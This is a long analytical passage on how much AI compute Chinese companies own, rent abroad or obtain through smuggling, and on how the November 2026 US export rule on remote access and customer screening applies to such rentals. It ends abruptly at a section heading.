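Aqib Zakaria, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of compute, including an estimate of what they rent. That is 14% of the 20 million sold worldwide.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
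| Chips designed by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Zakaria is most confident about legal purchases, because the sellers are publicly traded companies whose accounts reveal a good deal. But the table understates China's capacity for inference (running trained models), because H100-equivalents don't account for memory. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at inference.

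To estimate rentals, Zakaria gave each known project a range of possible sizes. A computer repeatedly picked a random size for each project and added them up, and Zakaria used the median result as the estimate. Zakaria also multiplied the known projects by an uncertain factor to allow for undiscovered ones, though there is little evidence for what that factor should be. Zakaria considers neoclouds, newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, the least understood part of the market.

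A customer's distance from a rented data center hardly matters for training, because the chips mostly exchange results with one another inside the building. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented compute for large training runs, citing delays in sending data, but this objection is weak for a single data center. Delays would be a problem for a company that tried to train one model across several distant sites.

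In a companion article in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino starts from demand and also arrives at 2.8 million. He estimates that chatbots, business software, recommendation feeds and other services keep 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. He assumes chips for such services are busy 55% of the time, so China needs about 431,000. Training adds about 128,000, for a minimum of roughly 558,000.

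Corvino then assumes that only 20% of the chips China has acquired are working at any moment, since many are in transit, awaiting installation or idle between training runs. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million. The result depends heavily on this assumption, falling to 1.9 million at 30% and rising to 5.6 million at 10%.

The division also appears to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for requests or idle between training runs, and dividing by 20% adjusts for that idleness again. Only about 271,000 H100-equivalents are working at an average moment (237,000 for services and about 34,000 for training). Dividing 271,000 by 0.2 gives about 1.4 million, half of Corvino's result. The match between the two articles is therefore weak evidence for the 2.8 million figure, and it is no evidence for the rented part, because an estimate of demand does not separate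 rented chips from owned ones.

Estimates also differ on how much renting adds to the computing power China owns. By Zakaria's figures, about a million rented H100-equivalents add 56% to the 1.8 million in China. King says the million that ChinaTalk estimates would add at least 80%, which implies that China owns no more than 1.25 million. King's ownership figure probably leaves out smuggled chips, which would explain most of the difference.

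### Restricted chips inside China

Smuggling matters for a policy of renting because it gives Chinese companies another way to get the same chips, and the Qingyang contract suggests that smuggled chips may be for rent too. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that, excluding rentals abroad, smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and news reports allege that nearly 300,000 were diverted or disappeared. Any addition for undetected smuggling is mostly a guess, and Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80%. Epoch AI's estimate is higher than Zakaria's 452,000 mainly because it assumes that more of the smuggled chips were Blackwells.

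A newer estimate is higher still. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article published on December 4 for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is about 750,000 chips. They would have the computing power of nearly 1.9 million H100s if all were Blackwells, and less if many were older. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the chips' own power use, there would be about twice as many chips. Some of the difference from Epoch AI's figure comes from another year of smuggling.

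Nanos and colleagues support their claim with trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. This gap does not prove smuggling, because China records where a server was made while Taiwan records where it went first. If a server goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia, China counts it as an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia. Prices are better evidence, because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is about what an AI server costs and far more than an ordinary one.

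The paper estimates the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would be about 220,000 chips. The public data therefore account for less than a third of the 750,000, and the rest depends on earlier years and on SemiAnalysis's private sources.

Such estimates go out of date quickly, as did Grunewald's forecast for 2026. He expected China to acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents during the year, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. At the same 2.5-to-one conversion, that is 800,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 375,000 to 1.5 million. He expected legal H200 imports to make up about 60% of the total and Huawei chips about 25%. The rest would be smuggled chips and Huawei chips made illegally abroad through intermediaries.

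Since an H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, the forecast implied about 480,000 legal H200s. Judging by its accounts, Nvidia had sold China at most about 135,000 by late October, and it stopped shipping them in November. But if the 220,000 chips in the trade data were smuggled Blackwells, they would add 550,000 H100-equivalents, far more than the 120,000 or so Grunewald expected from illegal sources. China may have ended up close to the forecast total, with much more of it coming from smugglers than expected.

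### The American share of the market

American companies run most of the world's rentable AI compute. King attributes about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, or 80%, to cloud companies headquartered in the United States. The share is approximate because the 16 million includes chips sold to a group of other Nvidia customers, some of which are probably foreign, and leaves out chips owned by American companies that don't rent them out. The share is also based on who owns the chips, so it includes those in American companies' data centers in Malaysia as well as in Virginia.

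An order from Washington to American cloud companies would affect most of the world's supply. But Chinese companies need only a small part of it. A million H100-equivalents is about 5% of the world total, and a few large foreign operators could provide that much if they could buy the chips.

The comparison with China's own stock is less certain. King projects that Chinese companies will own less than 5% as much compute as American ones in 2026. Zakaria's estimate of 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China is about 11% of the 16 million that King attributes to American cloud companies. These figures cover different dates and different sets of companies, and King's projection again seems to leave out smuggled chips.

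### Why no government knows the total

The US government can learn from an export license where a chip is going, but usually not who will use it remotely. Cloud companies know who pays them, but as far as King is aware, they do not share figures on Chinese use with the government, if they track that use at all. Zakaria asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have made cloud companies identify their foreign customers, but the government never put it into effect.

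Beijing has better information about chips on its own territory. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 runs at about one petaflop at 16-bit precision. If the speech used that precision, China had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at home, close to Zakaria's 1.8 million. A domestic total like this leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent in Johor or Jakarta.

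The license applications that the November rule requires could give BIS its first systematic record of these rentals, though they will cover only the customers that operators identify and report.

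## When renting computing power counts as an export

From 2022, the US government controlled shipments of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but not those companies' remote access to chips elsewhere. The November 2026 rule requires a license for the chips but still doesn't regulate remote access, so it applies only if the chips go abroad.

### Why BIS did not treat compute as an export

According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The 2009 conclusion came in an advisory opinion, a letter that answers a company's question about the rules. Similarly, BIS held that no export took place when a foreign customer ran a program on an American server, as long as the customer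 could not download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology. In each case, BIS asked whether the foreign customer had received a controlled item, and a customer who rents an H100 receives only the results of its own calculations.

After the October 2022 chip controls took effect, this position left two gaps. In third countries such as Malaysia, an operator could import the chips without a license and then rent them to anyone. Chips in U.S. data centers were never exported, so export controls didn't apply to them. The government can narrow the first gap by attaching conditions to the shipment, but it can't do that for a chip that goes from Nvidia to a data center in Virginia.

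One set of rules covers services in both places. BIS can forbid Americans to support certain foreign activities, including work for Chinese military intelligence, even if no item is transferred. In May 2025 it warned cloud companies that supplying compute to train a model for such purposes could require a license. The requirement applies only if the operator knows the purpose, so it did not restrict ordinary commercial rentals.

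### The Remote Access Security Act

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS summarizes them in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a notice about a different rule. It may regulate exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction. It may also list foreign organizations and end uses that threaten national security, and restrict the flow of items to them.

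The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to this list of regulated acts. It defines remote access broadly as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. BIS could then require a license for the rental itself, wherever the chip is, which could close both gaps. BIS would still have to write the rules and decide which customers, chips and quantities they covered, so the bill alone would not ban any rentals.

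The House of Representatives passed an earlier version of the bill in September 2024, but it lapsed when the Senate did not act. The House passed the current bill by a large margin in January 2026, but it has not become law. If the two chambers don't agree on a text before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

### What the November rule requires

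The government released its rule on November 16, 2026, days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal at the company. The Information had reported in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* that the rule was in preparation, so the resignation probably had more to do with its timing than its content.

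The main provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. It is an end-use control, which means that the need for a license depends on what someone will do with the chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, a license is necessary to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips when three conditions hold:

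- The chips are destined for a data center that will give customers access to a "significant volume" of compute.
- That compute will go, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country in Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo.
- The person sending or transferring the chips has "knowledge" of this.

Group D:5 has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). For export control purposes, China includes Hong Kong. The customer has to be headquartered in one of these places, but the data center can be anywhere.

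In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the government can infer that awareness if a company ignores facts it has or deliberately avoids learning more. A server maker that sells 5,000 chips to a new Malaysian company with no visible customers would therefore be wise to ask who will use them. The rule also requires "robust due diligence" from chip exporters and data centers, including checks on who owns or controls their customers.

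The test for knowledge applies at the time of each transaction, but the obligation continues after the chips arrive. Suppose a Thai operator buys chips to serve Thai banks, then rents a large block of them to Alibaba a year later. Export law defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. The rental counts as such a change, so the operator needs a license even though the chips haven't moved. Morrison Foerster says this applies whether or not the operator took part in the original export.

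The rule still applies if a foreign manufacturer builds the chips into its own servers. Export law usually exempts foreign products in which controlled American parts make up only a small share of the value, but not when someone in the supply chain knows the chips will be used for a prohibited rental.

The parent-company test covers a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance because ByteDance has its headquarters in Beijing. It would also cover a Singapore reseller that rented chips on ByteDance's behalf. The test is less clear when a Chinese founder moves a startup's real headquarters to Singapore, or when Chinese investors control a company that has always been based there. The rule directs operators to look into Chinese ownership and control, but the license requirement depends on where the headquarters are.

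The test is still much broader than the Entity List, which names specific foreign organizations. A separate BIS rule would extend the list to certain affiliates of those organizations, but BIS has suspended it until January 10, 2027. The new requirement for data centers does not depend on that rule.

### The exception for recommender systems

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as software that selects videos on a social media site or products in an online shop. The government argues that these systems do not pose the same threat as models that could help with weapons design or cyberattacks.

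This could matter a great deal to ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is the largest known renter of chips in Southeast Asia. But the exemption depends on how the chips are used, and a cluster that ranks videos could also run a chatbot or help train a language model. An operator that relies on the exemption therefore has to know who its customer is and what the customer does with the chips.

### The threshold in chips and racks

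A rental becomes "significant" when the chips' combined total processing performance (TPP) exceeds 12 million, which takes at least 758 H100s.

Newer chips reach it sooner. The figures below are calculated from Nvidia's published speeds without sparsity. If a chip's TPP varies with precision, the highest value counts under export law.

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | Racks of 72 chips |
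|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | Usually sold in servers of 8 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 40,000 | 300 | 4.2 |
| GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 60,000 | 200 | 2.8 |
| Rubin | 140,000 to 200,000 | 60 to 86 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, has a range because Nvidia gives one 4-bit speed for training and a higher one for inference. The GB300's score also comes from its 4-bit speed, but at 8 bits it is no faster than the GB200. A group of 200 GB300s and a group of 300 GB200s are both exactly at the threshold, but a customer who trains models at 8 bits gets a third less usable compute from the GB300s.

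All the overseas rentals with known chip counts are far above the threshold. The smallest, INF Tech's rental of 2,304 Blackwell chips in Jakarta, comes to about 92 million TPP if the chips are GB200s, almost eight times the threshold.

A customer who stays below the threshold can still train a fairly strong model, because the threshold limits the chips' speed, measured in TPP, but not how long the customer may keep them. DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100. With 757 H100s, the same work would take about five months. Kimi K3 would have been much harder to train. With 300 GB200s, a final training run of the size that DePue estimates would take between 13 and 30 months, and the model would be out of date before it was finished.

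### Splitting a rental into smaller ones

The rule counts compute at a single data center or across "linked data centers", so renting 250 GB200s from each of ten data centers would not avoid the threshold if they were linked. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole.

This definition covers training more reliably than inference. Ten sites that train one model together must keep exchanging results, so they closely resemble linked data centers. In inference, each site can run its own copy of a finished model and answer different users. A Chinese company could rent from ten unconnected operators, send each a share of its users, and possibly stay below the threshold everywhere. The model would work just as well, though the company would face higher prices and more administration.

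The published explanation of the rule also leaves some doubt about whether an operator must add up the compute it rents to different Chinese customers. It refers in one place to compute for "companies" headquartered in the listed countries and in another to compute for "an entity". If ten unrelated Chinese startups each rent 100 H100s at one site, the total is 15.8 million TPP, but each has only about 1.6 million. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves these customers from the rest. It also lists the threshold and the method of adding up compute among the main subjects for public comment. For now, a cautious operator would assume that the combined total counts.

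### Licenses for five more countries

Under the second part of the rule, exporters have needed a license since November 19 to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The requirement has no threshold and does not depend on the customer, so an exporter needs a license even to send a single server to a Malaysian hospital.

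Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are excluded only from the destination requirement, subject to monthly reports. An American operator that rents a large cluster in Malaysia to a Chinese customer still falls under section 744.24.

The table shows how the two parts combine when an operator orders chips to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company.

| Operator and location | License because of the customer? | License because of the country? |
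|---|---|---|
| American operator in Virginia | No | No |
| American operator in Malaysia | Yes | No, with monthly reports |
| Malaysian operator in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese operator in Japan | Yes | No |

Oracle's cluster for ByteDance in Johor is an example of the second row. Tencent's contract with Datasection in Japan belongs in the fourth.

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to obtain chips of their own design from foreign factories. Chip factories must presume that an advanced chip is meant for data centers and needs a license unless they can show otherwise. The rule gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer comes from a country that faces a license requirement. It also formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its export category for model weights, so a Chinese customer who trains a model on rented chips can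 still take the weights to China.

### Whether the rule reaches rentals in the United States

Supplying chips to a data center in Virginia doesn't require a license, despite the phrase "data centers, wherever located." That phrase describes where the chips will operate, and the license requirement applies only when someone exports, reexports or transfers them. Nvidia does not export a chip by delivering it to Virginia. Shipping a chip there from a factory in Taiwan is not a reexport, because the chip has not gone from one foreign country to another. A change of customer in Virginia is not an in-country transfer, because that has to take place within a foreign country.

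The rest of the text supports this reading. The summary refers to "overseas data centers", and the background section describes the aim as controlling the use of computing power in foreign ones. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the rule as a response to remote computing "involving data centers in third countries".

News reports have sometimes blurred this distinction. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the chip research firm's December article, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. This makes little practical difference for a large rental in Malaysia. But if remote access were an export, the operator of a similar rental in Virginia would also need a license, which the rule does not require. Wiley more accurately says that the rule does not "entirely upend" the 2009 position but greatly narrows the exemption for compute.

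The license requirement may have one indirect effect on American sites. Suppose an operator rents 200 GB200s in Virginia and 200 in Johor to the same Chinese company and runs them as one system. If the chips in Virginia count toward the total for linked data centers, the operator would need a license for the chips in Johor. It could avoid needing one by moving the whole contract to Virginia.

The remaining access is therefore close to cloud-only access on the provider's own territory. RAND's proposal to rent through American operators lacked a way to keep Chinese customers from renting the same chips elsewhere, and the November rule now partly provides one. But there is little sign that the government wanted this outcome. The rule's stated purpose is to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models with American chips, which they can do as well on a cluster in Virginia as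 on one in Johor. More likely, the government went as far as its existing powers allowed.

The government also has less information about the rentals that remain. An operator in Malaysia has to tell BIS about a large Chinese customer when applying for a license, but the rule doesn't require this of an operator in Virginia. To stop American rentals too, the government could ask Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act or pressure the few companies that own most of the capacity.

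### How the government will judge applications

BIS will review applications for these rentals case by case. This standard is stricter than a presumption of approval but looser than a presumption of denial, which amounts to a ban with rare exceptions. Officials can refuse every application, approve most with conditions, or change their approach when relations with China change, so the rule does not determine whether Chinese companies will keep their access abroad.

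BIS's January 2026 policy on licensed chip sales indicates what conditions it might set for rentals. According to the Federal Register notice, applicants had to list remote users from China and seven other places, including users whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The buyer had to screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access, and an independent laboratory had to test every shipment before it left the United States. Rental licenses could carry similar requirements, along with a cap on compute or a ban on training.

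Beijing kept out most of the H200 chips approved for sale to China, which shows that a formal policy can be a poor guide to what happens. Beijing has less control over chips rented in Malaysia, so Washington's decisions on individual applications will probably matter more for rentals.

### The first weeks

Companies reacted before BIS had decided many applications. By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that operators or customers had delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Nvidia reportedly told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused related loans.

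Tencent agreed to pay $80,000 per chip in Japan. At that price, $12.58 billion would rent about 157,000 Blackwells, or nearly 400,000 H100-equivalents, which is about two-fifths of the million that Chinese companies were probably renting before the rule. The true effect on Chinese companies is likely to be smaller, because the $12.58 billion includes delayed business as well as cancellations. Some of that business may also have come from non-Chinese customers, since the destination requirement holds up chips for everyone in the five countries.

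SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may move training back to China and run their finished models abroad. The threshold makes this plausible, because a company can spread inference over many small sites more easily than training. But it would conflict with Beijing's wish for inference to run in China on Chinese chips. Developers who move training back would need more of the Nvidia chips already in China, including smuggled ones, or would have to train on Huawei chips.

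Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect can arrive under the old terms until December 21, 2026. Data centers that were already renting significant compute to Chinese companies need a license by February 17, 2027, to continue.

### Disputes over authority and procedure

The legal objection to the rule is that BIS is indirectly regulating a service. BIS maintained for 17 years that its regulations did not cover compute. Congress has also considered a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests lawmakers thought it had none. The government can reply that it still does not regulate compute. The 2018 law lets BIS restrict items because of their end use, and BIS has done so with chips for Chinese supercomputers since 2022. The rule's explanation calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones.

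The reply is convincing for new shipments, and fairly convincing for an operator that takes on a Chinese customer later, because the law explicitly treats a change in end use as a transfer. A court may not settle the matter soon, because the 2018 law exempts BIS from most of the usual judicial review. A challenger would have to argue that the agency had clearly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

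Critics have also questioned how the rule was drafted. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This does not make the rule invalid, since BIS issued it, but BIS must explain to operators terms it did not draft, such as "linked data centers".

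The government also put the 132-page rule into effect without asking for public comment first. The 2018 law allows this, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027. Advance notice would have given operators time to point out ambiguities, but it would also have given Chinese customers time to sign contracts and import chips before the rule applied.

### Rentals that began before the rule

The government's case is weakest for existing rentals. An operator in Johor may have imported its chips legally in 2025 and rented them to the same Chinese company ever since. It has not exported anything since November 19, and neither the use nor the user has changed, so it is hard to identify a transfer that would require a license.

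The wording of the 90-day deadline seems to reflect the difficulty. An operator that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions", so BIS is threatening the operator's supply of new chips rather than directly ordering it to stop using the ones it has. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule also makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely. If the government maintains that some of those rentals were already illegal, operators could face penalties for deals that their lawyers had approved. They would defend themselves by citing BIS's own opinions of 2009 and 2014.

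A large operator will probably comply however a court might rule. Datasection and Oracle need new chips every year to stay in business, and losing access to Nvidia would hurt them far more than losing one customer.

### Who has reason to comply

The same threat has little effect on an operator that doesn't expect to buy again. Someone can set up a company in a country outside the five, import one large shipment of chips, rent them to a Chinese customer through an intermediary and never place another order. By the time BIS puts the company on the Entity List, the chips are already installed and can run for years.

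The government also puts pressure on host countries. Under the rule, a country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. Malaysia has good reason to cooperate because it wants more data centers. But heavy penalties on an entire country would also hurt operators that obey the rule, so the government may hesitate to impose them over a few hidden rentals.

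John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step" in the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said it would close loopholes that China had exploited for years. The rule largely closes them for openly Chinese customers of established foreign operators, unless BIS grants licenses. It does much less about customers who hide who they are, because an operator can try in good faith to comply and still not know that it needs a license.

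## Whether a provider can tell who its customers are

RAND's case for renting assumes that an operator can find out who is behind an account and turn away customers linked to the Chinese military. Proposals for screening cloud customers borrow from the "know your customer" rules in US law, which require banks to identify their clients.

Customer identity checks should work fairly well when an operator wants to know who is renting a large cluster. They are much weaker for small rentals and for operators that earn more by not asking. They also can't easily distinguish the Chinese companies that RAND would allow to rent from those it would not.

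### The steps of a check

Suppose a newly registered company in Singapore asks an operator in Malaysia for 2,500 Blackwell chips. The operator first asks for the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and directors, and checks them against government registers. This establishes that the company exists, but registering a company costs little.

The beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company, come next. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adopts the US Treasury definition, which covers anyone who holds at least 25% of the company or exercises "substantial control" over it. The definition includes control because the person in charge may own few shares on paper.

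The operator then traces its customer's ownership, possibly through several holding companies, up to the ultimate parent. A check of owners alone might have missed INF Tech, which has an American founder but is based in Shanghai. A joint venture is harder to classify because it may have parents in two countries. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that BIS has not settled whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent.

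The operator then checks these names for links to forbidden organizations. It can compare them with the Entity List and the Treasury's sanctions list in seconds, but it may miss an alias or an unlisted affiliate. Finding military links that appear on no list takes more judgment. Egan and Heim suggest checking for directors' ties to research institutes in a country of concern, money from an unclear source, and internet connections or large data transfers that lead back to such a country. None of these signs is conclusive. A customer can hide its location with a virtual private network, and the Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives would have left little trace in the operator's network traffic.

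The operator has to repeat the checks over time, because a company that rents eight chips in January may want 800 in June or have new owners by then. Egan and Heim would also have operators ask which companies a customer passes its compute on to. This matters a great deal when the customer is a cloud company. If Alibaba rents a cluster in Malaysia and resells part of it, the Malaysian operator can fully verify Alibaba and still know nothing about Alibaba's customers.

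### The proposal of 2023 and the draft rule of 2024

Egan and Heim's scheme for checking customers would apply only to those whose total use reached about the number of operations needed to train a leading model of the time, such as GPT-4. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so only a handful of customers would have qualified in 2023. Providers bill by the chip-hour, and they can convert chip-hours into operations without looking at a customer's data or code. Providers would start the full check before a customer reached the threshold, keep records, and report customers who fit a "high-risk" profile to the government.

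This measure adds up use over time, so unlike the threshold in the November 2026 rule, it would eventually catch a customer who keeps renting a small cluster.

The two schemes also screen for different customers. Egan and Heim opposed a general ban on Chinese customers because they thought it would take business from American cloud companies and encourage China to build its own supply. They proposed refusing large amounts of compute only to organizations on the Entity List that lacked a license. The November rule applies to all Chinese companies, listed or not.

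The broader rule, which requires all Chinese companies to get a license, is easier to enforce because a military institute would need a front outside China to evade it. If only listed organizations are forbidden, the institute can get compute through any unlisted Chinese company, and a foreign operator has little chance of finding out. RAND's proposal depends on the hardest kind of check because it would admit ordinary Chinese customers and exclude those that work for the military.

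In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies, and the foreign companies that resell their services, to verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department based the proposal on emergency powers against malicious cyber activity instead of export law, so it would have covered rentals in Virginia, which the November 2026 rule does not. The proposal never took effect, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it, President Biden's order on AI.

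### Small customers who got through

In August 2024, Reuters examined public tender documents and found that eleven state-linked Chinese organizations had sought restricted technology through cloud services. Shenzhen University, for example, went through a Chinese intermediary and spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon cloud account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips.

This is weak evidence that screening fails, because the law did not require screening and the organizations did not hide their plans. But the case shows that an operator may know little about a customer who buys through someone else. It also suggests that eleven is a minimum, since an organization with something to hide would not publish a tender.

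Developers that sell access to finished models have had more trouble identifying their customers, although they try to exclude Chinese ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million answers from its Claude models. That is an average of fewer than 700 answers per account, which a busy programmer could easily request in a month. Some of the access came through resellers. Anthropic detected the accounts by looking for patterns across many of them, after the developers had collected the answers.

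A customer who needs thousands of linked chips cannot rent them through thousands of small accounts, the way someone could buy a model's answers. But a customer who only wants to run a trained model can rent separate servers, and would be about as hard to find as someone buying answers through many small accounts.

### Megaspeed

The most prominent case involves an operator, Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out compute for AI training. It was one of Nvidia's largest chip customers, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 over the scandal centered on Megaspeed, and Nvidia reinstated him on November 23.

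US authorities have investigated the company since 2024. They suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China and of selling Chinese companies remote access to chips elsewhere (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). Before the November rule, generally only the diversion would have been illegal.

The official steps so far are these:

| Date | Step |
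|---|---|
| 2024 | US authorities open an investigation |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list; US and Singaporean officials inspect the company and interview its chief executive at the time, Alice Huang |
| November 17, 2026 | The Commerce and Justice departments publish details of the investigation, which is now a criminal one led by the Justice Department |
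| November 23, 2026 | BIS announces that it is adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List |

The details about Nvidia's records and its no-sell list come from the departments' joint statement, as summarized in *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

None of these steps is a finding that Megaspeed broke the law. BIS listed the seven companies because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips, and Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not state in the rule that a diversion had occurred. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government had investigated Alice Huang and released her because "there was no basis for further prosecution", according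 to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Singapore is still investigating whether the company broke Singaporean law.

Even so, the case exposes a weakness in know-your-customer schemes, which rely on the operator to check the renter. Someone else has to check the operator, most obviously the chip seller. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month after investigators asked for its records, which suggests the government's inquiry prompted the decision, though Nvidia may have had doubts of its own. According to Faisal, Nvidia's directory still listed Megaspeed as a cloud partner in November 2026.

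The names on the list also show that checking ownership can take a lot of work. The seven companies are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and two of them share the alias 7Road International. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* describes another, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. If that is right, an operator that checked only the company's name would have missed that it belonged to Alibaba, one of the largest technology companies in China.

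An inspection like the one in June 2025 can show whether the chips are where they should be, because officials can count them. It is less useful for finding out who has been logging in, which requires the operator's customer contracts, payment records and access logs.

### Why large rentals are easier to check

Tencent's contract in Japan gives a rough idea of current prices. At $80,000 per chip, it comes to about $3 an hour if it runs for three years, or less than $2 if it runs for five. Customers who rent a few chips for a short time usually pay more. The table uses $3 throughout.

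| Rental of Blackwell chips | Chip-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One server of 8 chips for a month | 5,840 | $17,500 |
| 300 chips, the most that need no license, for a year | 2.6 million | $7.9 million |
| 2,500 chips for 75 days | 4.5 million | $13.5 million |
| 2,500 chips for three years | 66 million | $197 million |
| 15,000 chips for three years | 394 million | $1.2 billion |

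Few companies can commit $200 million to a rental, and fewer could do so without a known business that explains where the money comes from. The operator has a financial reason to find out who the customer is, since it often has to buy the chips for that customer and would be left with the debt if the customer stopped paying. Its lenders will want to know who pays the rent. The hardware seller may also know who the customer is, as Aivres did in the Jakarta deal.

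An operator can therefore spend heavily on checking a large customer. A $1 million investigation, with lawyers and visits to the customer's offices, would add half a percent to the cost of a $197 million contract. Nobody would spend $1,000 checking a customer for a $17,500 rental, because that could use up much of the profit. The small customer will at most have to supply some documents and pass an automatic search of the lists.

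The low cost of a single training run weakens this argument. Kimi K3's final run would cost about $13.5 million in the middle of DePue's range, roughly a quarter of the estimate for GPT-4 that Egan and Heim cited. Thousands of companies could plausibly spend that much, so a provider could not identify the customer from the price alone. A developer also needs compute for experiments, which is one reason to sign a longer contract, but it could run those elsewhere.

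However, the operator still sees the size of the order. A training cluster of 2,500 chips is hard to split among unrelated operators and is more than eight times the license threshold, so the operator knows it must ask who wants the chips, though the answer may be false.

Orders for inference are easier to split among providers than orders for training. Egan and Heim would let providers share customer information to detect split orders, but US antitrust law restricts what competitors may tell one another, so they recommend that the government publish guidance on what is allowed. Banks faced a similar problem when they had to report cash transactions above $10,000. Some clients broke their transactions into smaller ones to avoid the reports, and Congress eventually made that a crime.

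### Operators that would rather not know

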